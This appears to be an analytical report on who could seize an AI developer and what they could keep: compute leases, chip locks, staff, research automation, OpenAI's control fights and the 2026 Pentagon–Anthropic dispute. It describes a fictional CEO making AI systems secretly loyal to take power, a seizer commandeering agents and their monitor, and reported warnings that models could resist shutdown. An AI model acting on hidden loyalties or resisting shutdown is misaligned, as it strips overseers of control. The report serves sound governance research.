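Anyone who seized a developer that rents its compute would also take on the rent. SpaceX still owns Colossus 1, the site that Anthropic leased in May 2026. Anthropic expected its payments to SpaceX to reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, about 59% of its revenue.

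This makes r very sensitive to what customers do. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If a seizure drove away customers who provide slightly more than two fifths of the revenue, the remaining revenue would no longer cover the compute bill. Anthropic's cash could fill the gap for a while if the seizer got access to the accounts. The seizer could also cancel some leases, but would then lose the chips.

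A cloud company or a host state could avoid the rent because it owns the buildings or can commandeer them, but it would still need new chips to keep its share of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. At those rates, a seizer who held a tenth of the total and got no new chips would hold less than 4% a year later by the first measure and about 2% by the second.

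Replacing the usual suppliers is hard even for a large state. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia built with chips from the Chinese company Huawei has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's Tennessee site, which is the largest in the world. One site is weak evidence of China's total capacity, but Huawei has had years to prepare for losing access to foreign chips, while someone who seized an American developer might have no time to prepare.

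### Locks built into chips

Hardware could let outsiders switch off seized chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The second processor could block large computations without a valid licence. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed an approved update regularly, for example every three months.

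The same device could protect model weights. It would encrypt them before they left the enclosure, and only other approved chips could decrypt them, so a thief could not run the stolen file on an ordinary computer. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip.

These locks would reduce r for both theft and occupation. Suppose someone seizes a data centre whose chips would normally be useful for three years. If the chips stop working after three months without an update, the seizer can use them for a twelfth of that time.

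But locking chips gives power to whoever holds the keys. Under the proposal, anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states that must agree could set its rules. If one office issued every licence, a faction that captured the office could control all the chips without entering a data centre. Suppose a faction has a 10% chance of winning over or coercing any one keyholder. Requiring approval from three out of five keyholders, rather than just one, would cut its chance of success from 10% to about 0.9%, if its chances with each are independent. The protection is much weaker if all five live under a government that can pressure them together.

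Petrie and colleagues also discuss rules that would permanently allow certain uses of a chip. These rules would protect owners if someone captured the licensing office, but a thief could also use the chip in those ways.

The locks have only been proposed, and they would govern only chips built with them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules. The enclosures would have to withstand tampering by states, which are also among the most likely seizers.

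### Staff and what they know

A small number of people may account for much of a developer's value. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, as saying there might be only "double digits" of top researchers behind the biggest innovations in AI. The article also cites reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure key researchers from rivals. If Davidson is right, losing a few dozen people could greatly reduce the value of a seized developer, and those people would easily find work elsewhere.

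The seizer could try to pay the researchers to stay. Ten people at $100 million each would cost $1 billion, a small sum relative to the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Money may not be enough if they object to the seizer or expect the next model to be used in ways they oppose. Departing staff can also strengthen a competitor, as Venezuela's dismissed oil managers did in Colombia. The reported bonuses are evidence of what rivals will pay for researchers, but not of how many would leave after a seizure.

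Some of what researchers know is valuable even without the researchers. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from an outside report on its research in November 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A person can memorize an idea like that and leave with it. It is worth most to a rival developer, which already has the chips and staff to use it.

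### Which assets are easiest to take and to switch off

Nobody has measured how lootable these assets are, so the order in the table, from easiest to hardest to take, is a judgement.

| Asset | How lootable it is | Who could switch it off | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Very; one person can remember them | Nobody | Until rivals work them out |
| Model weights | Very, for someone who already has access | Nobody, unless chips have locks | Months if sold openly; perhaps a year or more if used in secret |
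| Individual chips | Somewhat; costly and portable, but of little use alone | A licensing office, if they have locks | A few years |
| Data centres | Hardly | Power companies, suppliers, owners and the host state | Years, but less each year without new chips |
| Income from customers | Hardly | Customers, banks and courts | As long as customers stay |
| Skilled staff | Not at all | The staff themselves | As long as they stay |

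The assets at the top suit a small group or a foreign spy service, which could take them without holding any territory, but they lose value quickly or need other assets to be useful. The assets at the bottom produce lasting income, but only if many people outside the seizer's control cooperate. The host state is the main exception, because it can compel banks, landlords and power companies within its borders, though it cannot easily compel people to have good ideas.

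### What changes if AI does the research

If AI systems did the research, a seizer could lose the staff and still produce new models, so r would rise.

The more research AI can do alone, the faster research can continue after a seizure, but how much faster depends on whether AI can replace people at every step. Let a be the fraction of research work that AI can do alone, and s the fraction of staff who stay after a seizure. If people and AI are interchangeable, research continues at a + (1 − a)·s of its former pace. If a fifth of the staff stay, research runs at 20% of its former pace when AI can do none of the work, 60% when it can do half and 92% when it can do nine tenths.

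But if every project also needs a person for one step, such as deciding what to try next, the remaining staff can start only a fifth as many projects. The pace of research then stays at 20% however much of the other work AI does, and jumps to 100% once AI can do that step too. A would-be seizer would see little change in r for years and then a very large one.

The evidence from late 2026 fits the second case better. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured, so the 26% is not a value for *a*.

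OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports similar figures. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

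METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data before producing the outside report that Anthropic edited. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one unusually large training run may have inflated the trend in test scores, Rodriguez reports. Without that run, the scores suggest progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR relied mainly on other evidence, but Anthropic removed most of it from the public version. Even if METR's figure is right, human researchers remained in control of the process and mostly used AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

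Two tests by outsiders suggest what AI still lacks. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but soon dropped them because of poor data, and they didn't change course when their approach failed. The test was small, the reviewers knew AI had written the agents' papers, and developers have better models internally than outsiders can use. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the strongest then on sale, real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees.

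In late 2026, a seizer who lost most of the researchers would probably lose most of the developer's future value. That could change soon if AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration within a year. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, automated research is the core of the company's business plan because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

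Automation would also make compute more important to a seizer. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. As agents replace people, a seizer needs less consent from engineers and more from whoever supplies the chips and power. The increase in r would therefore be largest for a cloud company or a host state, and much smaller for insiders who rent everything.

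Seizing AI systems would also let a few people direct much more work. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, with a monitoring system that checked every action before the agents carried it out. A seizer who controlled the agents' instructions and the monitor wouldn't have to persuade thousands of employees to cooperate. The agents might still be unreliable. CBS News reports that Anthropic has warned its models could act against a user's intentions or resist being shut down. A seizer without the people who trained the models would find such faults harder to fix.

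A thief would benefit from automation too. A stolen model that could do research might help build its successor, which would slow the ageing in the earlier example. But the developer would have the same model and far more compute, so the thief would probably still fall behind.

### How far AI resembles oil

The "intelligence curse" argument holds that advanced AI will affect governments and companies as oil has affected many oil-producing states. Governments funded mainly by oil depend little on taxes from their citizens, so they have less reason to pay for schools or to give people a say in government. AI might similarly let governments and companies earn most of their income without human workers. The effect could be stronger than oil's, because AI keeps improving and doesn't run out. Proponents cite Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, as evidence that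 a country can avoid the curse.

The argument is about how powerful people would treat everyone else, but r makes it relevant to seizures. If an income doesn't depend on citizens or staff, a usurper can keep it without their consent.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare AI with oil, noting that companies have presented both as the key to growth and national power. They also compare the contracts behind each. In the 20th century, Western oil companies signed concessions with Middle Eastern governments that gave the companies exclusive rights to land, which weakened the governments' control of their own territory. AI companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres and models, and Yew and colleagues worry that the buyers could become dependent in a similar way. If they are right, the foreign supplier might still control the updates,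 spare parts and next model after a government seized such a data centre.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies present AI as something that any country can grow. If someone seizes one developer, a rival can try to build another, which nobody could do with an oilfield. A seized developer also needs continued investment to keep its value, because its chips and models fall behind if nobody replaces them. A captured oilfield needs maintenance too, but the oil in the ground doesn't become obsolete in a year.

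AI income also depends on customers. Oil producers need buyers too, as Iran found after nationalizing its oil industry in 1951, but oil is much the same whoever sells it. Businesses that use an AI model send it confidential data every day, so they would have good reason to switch to a competitor if they didn't trust the new owners, and they often could. Even if a highly automated economy consisted largely of AI companies and governments trading with each other, as a supporter of the intelligence curse argument might suggest, those customers could still refuse to buy. Customers matter less to a government that wants models for its own army or police, because it doesn't need to sell anything.

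Some of the evidence on natural resources still applies to AI despite these differences. The finding that access matters more than size should hold, because it depends on who can reach the income, not on what produces it. Locks on chips could make weights harder for a seizer to exploit, much as an offshore oil well is harder to exploit than a pipeline on land. The idea of lootability also applies, although a stolen model is hard to use without a lot of compute, even if it is easy to carry. A small group could therefore find it difficult to use its first theft to finance a larger seizure, whereas armed groups in Africa were able to do this with mines.

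Estimates of how violence responds to prices apply poorly to AI. A stolen barrel of oil is worth twice as much when the oil price doubles, but if demand for AI doubles, a developer may be worth twice as much while the price of what last year's model can do keeps falling. A boom in AI therefore raises the reward for controlling a developer, or for stealing its newest model, far more than it raises the value of a copy someone already has.

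## Contests for control inside AI developers

Founders, directors and staff have fought over control of OpenAI several times since 2017. These fights are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, later sued the company, and the case made private emails, notes and sworn testimony public.

### The founders' dispute of 2017 and 2018

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By the summer of 2017 its leaders, including Musk, agreed that it needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for compute. In August an OpenAI system beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches. That night Musk emailed his co-founders that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event" (OpenAI, 2024).

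Musk asked for a majority of OpenAI's shares, the chief executive role and initial control of the board. His main leverage was his funding, which by his own count made up about 70% of OpenAI's cash donations. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he said that not having full control had hurt him before, and that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Musk also said that his control would soon end, because the board would grow to 12 or 16 people. But under his plan he could fill four of the first seven seats, and adding a director required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could therefore block a new one, so his four could have kept their majority indefinitely.

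Two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk on 20 September that they feared he would keep absolute control as the company approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), "despite current intent to the contrary". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". This is a commitment problem, because Musk could not credibly promise to give up power later. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once AGI was within reach, the company would matter much more than any individual.

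They also had doubts about Sam Altman, the fourth person in the talks. They asked why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motive. They admitted that they had avoided the question of control because they expected their shares to pay off within two or three years.

Musk ended the talks the same day and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. In early October he asked, through an intermediary, Shivon Zilis, for two more board seats and a promise that Sutskever and Brockman would not quit for some time. Brockman's notes from November show that the founders had a commitment problem of their own. He did not want to promise OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, because if it became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that they wanted Musk out. They considered removing him from the board but didn't,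 partly because Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong.

Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. He resigned in February 2018, and that December he estimated that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google unless it changed dramatically. He failed to gain control because he could withhold money but could not replace the researchers, who thought they could find other funders. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. OpenAI published these records while defending itself against Musk, so it probably selected ones that favour its side.

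### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, saying Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. Sutskever, one of the four, had written the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had hidden the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked it with the other people it named.

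Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible while most directors were friendly to Altman. Three directors left during 2023, including Zilis, who stepped down as Musk prepared to launch a rival developer, xAI. The departures reduced the board from nine members to six, so four votes became a majority.

The four directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman but too little support within OpenAI to keep him out. Executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless he returned. By Sutskever's account, Helen Toner, another of the four, answered that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud provider, which had offered them jobs. Within a week, Altman was back and most of the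 directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

Fortune (2025) blames Sutskever and Murati for acting too slowly and failing to win over key executives. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Both accounts could be right, since the directors prepared the dismissal in secret and had little support when they announced it.

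That weekend the directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic, a rival that had not planned a takeover, in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more receptive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

It is debatable whether OpenAI's directors or Altman's supporters tried to seize control of the company. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, so the seizure was arguably the campaign that forced them to reverse the decision and resign.

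### Why the staff could overrule the board

If the staff had left, the directors would have kept the company's name, contracts and model weights, but they would have had almost nobody to build the next model. The retained share, r, would have been very low. Microsoft also had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres OpenAI used, so the staff could have continued similar work at Microsoft.

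The letter solved the coordination problem that usually holds a faction back. Each employee could see how many others had signed, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign. Employees also had a financial reason to resist the board, which grew with OpenAI's value. A planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion, and it might have fallen through because of the crisis.

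This check protects whoever the staff support, for better or worse. In 2023 it defeated the directors whose job was to oversee the chief executive.

Automation would weaken the veto that staff hold by threatening to walk out. Suppose that directors give way only if a walkout would cut research by more than 40%. If AI can do none of the research, just over 40% of the staff must leave to make the directors give way. If AI can do half, just over 80% must leave. Once AI can do 60% or more, the directors could refuse even if everyone left. This assumes that AI can replace people at every step of research. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that it can't, in which case the staff keep their veto until it can.

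Sutskever and Brockman may have been right in 2017 about a developer close to AGI, even though leaving was still a powerful threat in 2023.

The power that staff lose would go to whoever can instruct the AI systems. A board might be able to enforce a dismissal without the staff's consent. But a chief executive who controlled the systems could refuse to leave, as Allen Wu did at Arm China, and keep the research running with few employees.

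### Musk's lawsuit and his bid

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. He had given it $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports. If he had won, a court would have overridden the board, but Musk would not have gained control himself.

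In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, including its control of the company. Musk said OpenAI should return to open, safety-focused work, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped converting to a for-profit. The board unanimously refused. A bidder for an ordinary company can take the offer directly to shareholders if the board refuses, but a nonprofit has no shareholders, so the board's decision was final.

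Even a rejected bid could affect OpenAI. OpenAI then planned to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, and a public offer made a low price harder to justify. OpenAI called the bid a sham. It accused Musk of years of harassment in counterclaims, which the judge allowed to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

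Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit while Musk's lawsuit was pending. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and saw signs that he had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked her to reject the charitable-trust claim and several others without a trial, but the main claims went to a jury in 2026.

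On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk argued that he had not understood what OpenAI was doing until 2023. The judge accepted the verdict and said she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot", as Fortune (2026) reports.

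Time limits on lawsuits make it risky to wait for a company to become more valuable before suing. If Musk had sued by 2021, he would have been fighting over a much less valuable OpenAI. By the time of the verdict, investors valued the company at $852 billion, but his claims had expired. This weakens the prediction that more valuable companies attract more lawsuits, because a claimant may not notice how much is at stake until it is too late to sue.

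The case was still unfinished in late 2026. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that the judge left antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft for a second phase. She doubted the claims because competition in AI is fierce, but asked both sides for fuller arguments. In July she appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. Musk promised to appeal the May verdict and asked for an early final judgment so that he could, but the judge had not granted it by about October.

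Two related cases also continue. xAI has appealed the dismissal of its claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets by hiring its staff. In Texas, a jury will hear claims by two of Musk's companies that OpenAI and Apple illegally agreed to protect their market positions. The trial is due to start on 15 March 2027 without Apple, which settled in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). These cases could cost OpenAI money or restrict its partnerships but are unlikely to decide who runs it.

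### Does the prize explain the timing?

If the prize effect drove these contests, people should have tried to take control when OpenAI's value jumped. The 2017 contest partly fits this pattern. OpenAI had about 55 staff and no product to sell, but the Dota win made its future look more valuable. It also needed money urgently, and raising it meant designing a new company, so the founders had to decide who would control that company. Distrust explains the failure of the talks better than the prize does, since everyone involved had agreed that a for-profit could be very valuable.

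The chance of success, p, explains the timing of Altman's 2023 dismissal better than the size of the prize does. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for much of that year, during which OpenAI's value roughly tripled, but he acted only when enough directors had left the board for the attempt to be more likely to succeed. Toner and the other two independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. Sutskever did, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares.

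A law firm's review in 2024 attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, but safety may still have mattered to some of the directors. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors who oversaw it.

Musk's later moves fit the prize effect best. He dismissed OpenAI's chances in 2018 and sued after ChatGPT made it one of the world's most valuable start-ups. But OpenAI says he repeatedly turned down shares in its for-profit arm that would have made him a lot of money. If the prize motivated him, he probably wanted control of OpenAI or an advantage for xAI more than a share of the profits. Personal hostility or sincere anger about what happened to the charity could also explain the timing, because OpenAI became more commercial as it became more valuable.

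Anthropic's history also suggests that a rise in a company's value is not enough to start a fight for control. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and were still united in late 2026, when the company was worth more than $1 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. People can leave to found a rival instead of fighting for control, but this becomes harder as developers need more compute. It was still possible in the mid-2020s, when Sutskever and Murati both founded companies after leaving OpenAI.

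In these few cases, distrust and changes in who held the votes explain the timing of people's actions better than the value of control does. Money was a clearer motive for those who resisted, since OpenAI's staff had valuable shares to protect. These disputes all took place at one company, mostly among the same few people, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

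### Rules that protect the people in charge

Companies can make an internal takeover harder by giving their founders shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has such shares at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. The 2026 listing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, also concentrated power in Elon Musk. A faction can't easily outvote a founder who holds a majority of the votes, but this also means that other shareholders can't use their votes to stop the founder from misusing the company.

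Anthropic's seven founders share 50.1% of the votes, so one who wanted to misuse the company would have to persuade at least three others. Two of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. But sharing the votes also means that a split among the founders could give a rival faction a lawful way to win control.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can act against the leadership only indirectly. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to choose directors willing to do so, and the founders' special share gives them no vote on those directors. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, they have a legal way to do something like what OpenAI's staff achieved in 2023 by threatening to quit. That would protect a popular chief executive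 from the trust, whether or not the trust was right to seek the dismissal.

The founders keep the same voting power when they sell or give away shares. Financial Express lists about 240 million shares for each founder, including some options. At the closing price on 20 November, each holding was worth between $21 billion and $22 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them with a little over $4 billion and the same vote. They would then have less financial reason to avoid decisions that would lower the share price. This could help them put safety before profit, but it could also mean they lose less money if they use the company for other purposes.

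According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of Anthropic's founders have left, its board will split into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. With seven directors, an outsider would have to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority. Anyone who captured the trust's special share could still choose most of the board, but the directors would remain bound by the rules on Anthropic's public-benefit purpose. That protection would depend on courts enforcing the rules.

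OpenAI has no comparable block of founders' votes. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. In January 2026 the Foundation owned a stake in the company worth about $130 billion. When this structure took effect in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been overseeing themselves. The structure blocks a hostile purchase like the one Musk attempted, but a faction that won a majority of the Foundation's board would control the company, as the four directors briefly did in 2023.

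Selling shares can also give outsiders more reason to leave a developer's current leadership in place. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Google bought about $10 billion of shares in Anthropic's listing and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. If a fight for control lowered Anthropic's value, both companies would now lose money as shareholders as well as suppliers.

### A chief executive who acts first

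Most of these rules protect a developer's leaders from challengers. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional chief executive of a leading American AI company who uses the company to take power. In 2027, he expects that the government will soon see how important AI is, and he fears that it will nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI. He also likes being in control.

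He therefore makes the company's AI systems secretly loyal to him before the government acts. The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special authority, but the systems still serve him. Over the next few years he becomes the real ruler of the United States, with the president as a figurehead.

He wants to act before the government steps in, and he is realistic to expect that it will. In July 2017 Brockman listed "Government project" as the third stage of OpenAI's path, after the nonprofit and the for-profit, but gave no date for it. If a government announces a plan for such a project long before it can carry it out, it might give a chief executive both a reason and the time to resist.

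The scenario depends on four assumptions:

- Developers can give their AI systems the goals they intend.
- Nobody can reliably check what goals a system has.
- One company in one country is well ahead of all others.
- The chief executive wants power enough to take it.

The first two assumptions are in tension, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, because a developer that cannot check a system's goals can't easily know whether it has instilled the right ones. This could deter a real chief executive, who would have to trust systems that he couldn't inspect and that might be using him for their own purposes. The third assumption did not hold in late 2026, when several developers had models of similar ability.

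AI Futures Project members' estimates of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not themselves take over. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were 70%, for example, the overall probability would be 1.4% to 14%. These figures exclude the chance of a takeover by a small group, which would raise the total. The estimates are personal judgements, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

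OpenAI's history offers limited support for the scenario. Its leaders distrusted each other enough to secretly plan a removal, and in 2017 two founders took the danger of a dictatorship seriously. But every open contest depended on other people's consent, and the directors lost in 2023 because they lacked it. The AI Futures Project argues that powerful AI could largely remove a plotter's need for human allies. It also thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a plot, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing harmful goals of their own.

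## Governments, foreign states and rivals as seizers

Outsiders vary greatly in how easily they could take over an AI developer. The host state makes the laws and commands the police, so it has the highest chance of success, p, and the lowest cost of trying, C. A foreign government, a rival company or a criminal gang would find it much harder to hold on to a developer, but each has easier ways to get what it wants.

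### How a host state can take control by degrees

A host state already benefits from a developer it leaves alone, so its S is high as well. It collects tax, buys the models and has an industry that other countries want. Nationalising the developer would risk these benefits, because staff and customers might leave.

Suppose a government gets 30 from a developer now. Control of the developer would be worth 100, but the government could keep only 40 of that after a seizure. Nationalisation has a 90% chance of success. The government would lose 2 by attempting it and another 10 if it failed, so it can expect 33, slightly more than it gets now. But suppose it could instead order the developer to do one thing that the developer has refused to do, which would be worth an extra 10. The government would lose 1 by issuing the order, which has an 80% chance of surviving in court. It keeps the original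 30 either way, so it can expect 37 and would prefer the order to nationalisation.

The US government has several partial measures of this kind. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. The government can also stop buying a developer's models and tell its contractors not to use them. It can use export controls to decide which foreigners may buy chips or models, and Congress could give it similar power over the release of new models at home. In 2026 the administration relied on voluntary checks. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed an order for voluntary government vetting of new models. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that leading developers signed a voluntary agreement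 in the autumn on internal controls, outside audits and security.

A government can also influence who runs a company without owning any of it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the White House was instrumental in reinstating Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive after a series of scandals.

Courts limit what an American president can do alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A president who tried to nationalise an AI developer by executive order would probably lose in court for the same reason, but a law that compensated the owners would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge.

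### Anthropic and the US defence department

The US government used or threatened several of these measures against Anthropic in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

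According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat to invoke the Act came close to a seizure, because the government would have taken over a central decision about the product while leaving the owners in place.

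Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic much of its compute, are military contractors. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have cut Anthropic off from both, so a host state can threaten a developer's compute without physically seizing it.

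The department argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. He also said it had wanted a role in operational decisions, citing its suggestion that the department call for permission when it needed an exception to the restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a milder case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain about what the system will do.

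Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce the usage policy in its contract.

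The department had relied on two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. She found the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to declare the company essential to national security. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close".

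On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

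In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael maintained his position on 20 November, telling CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

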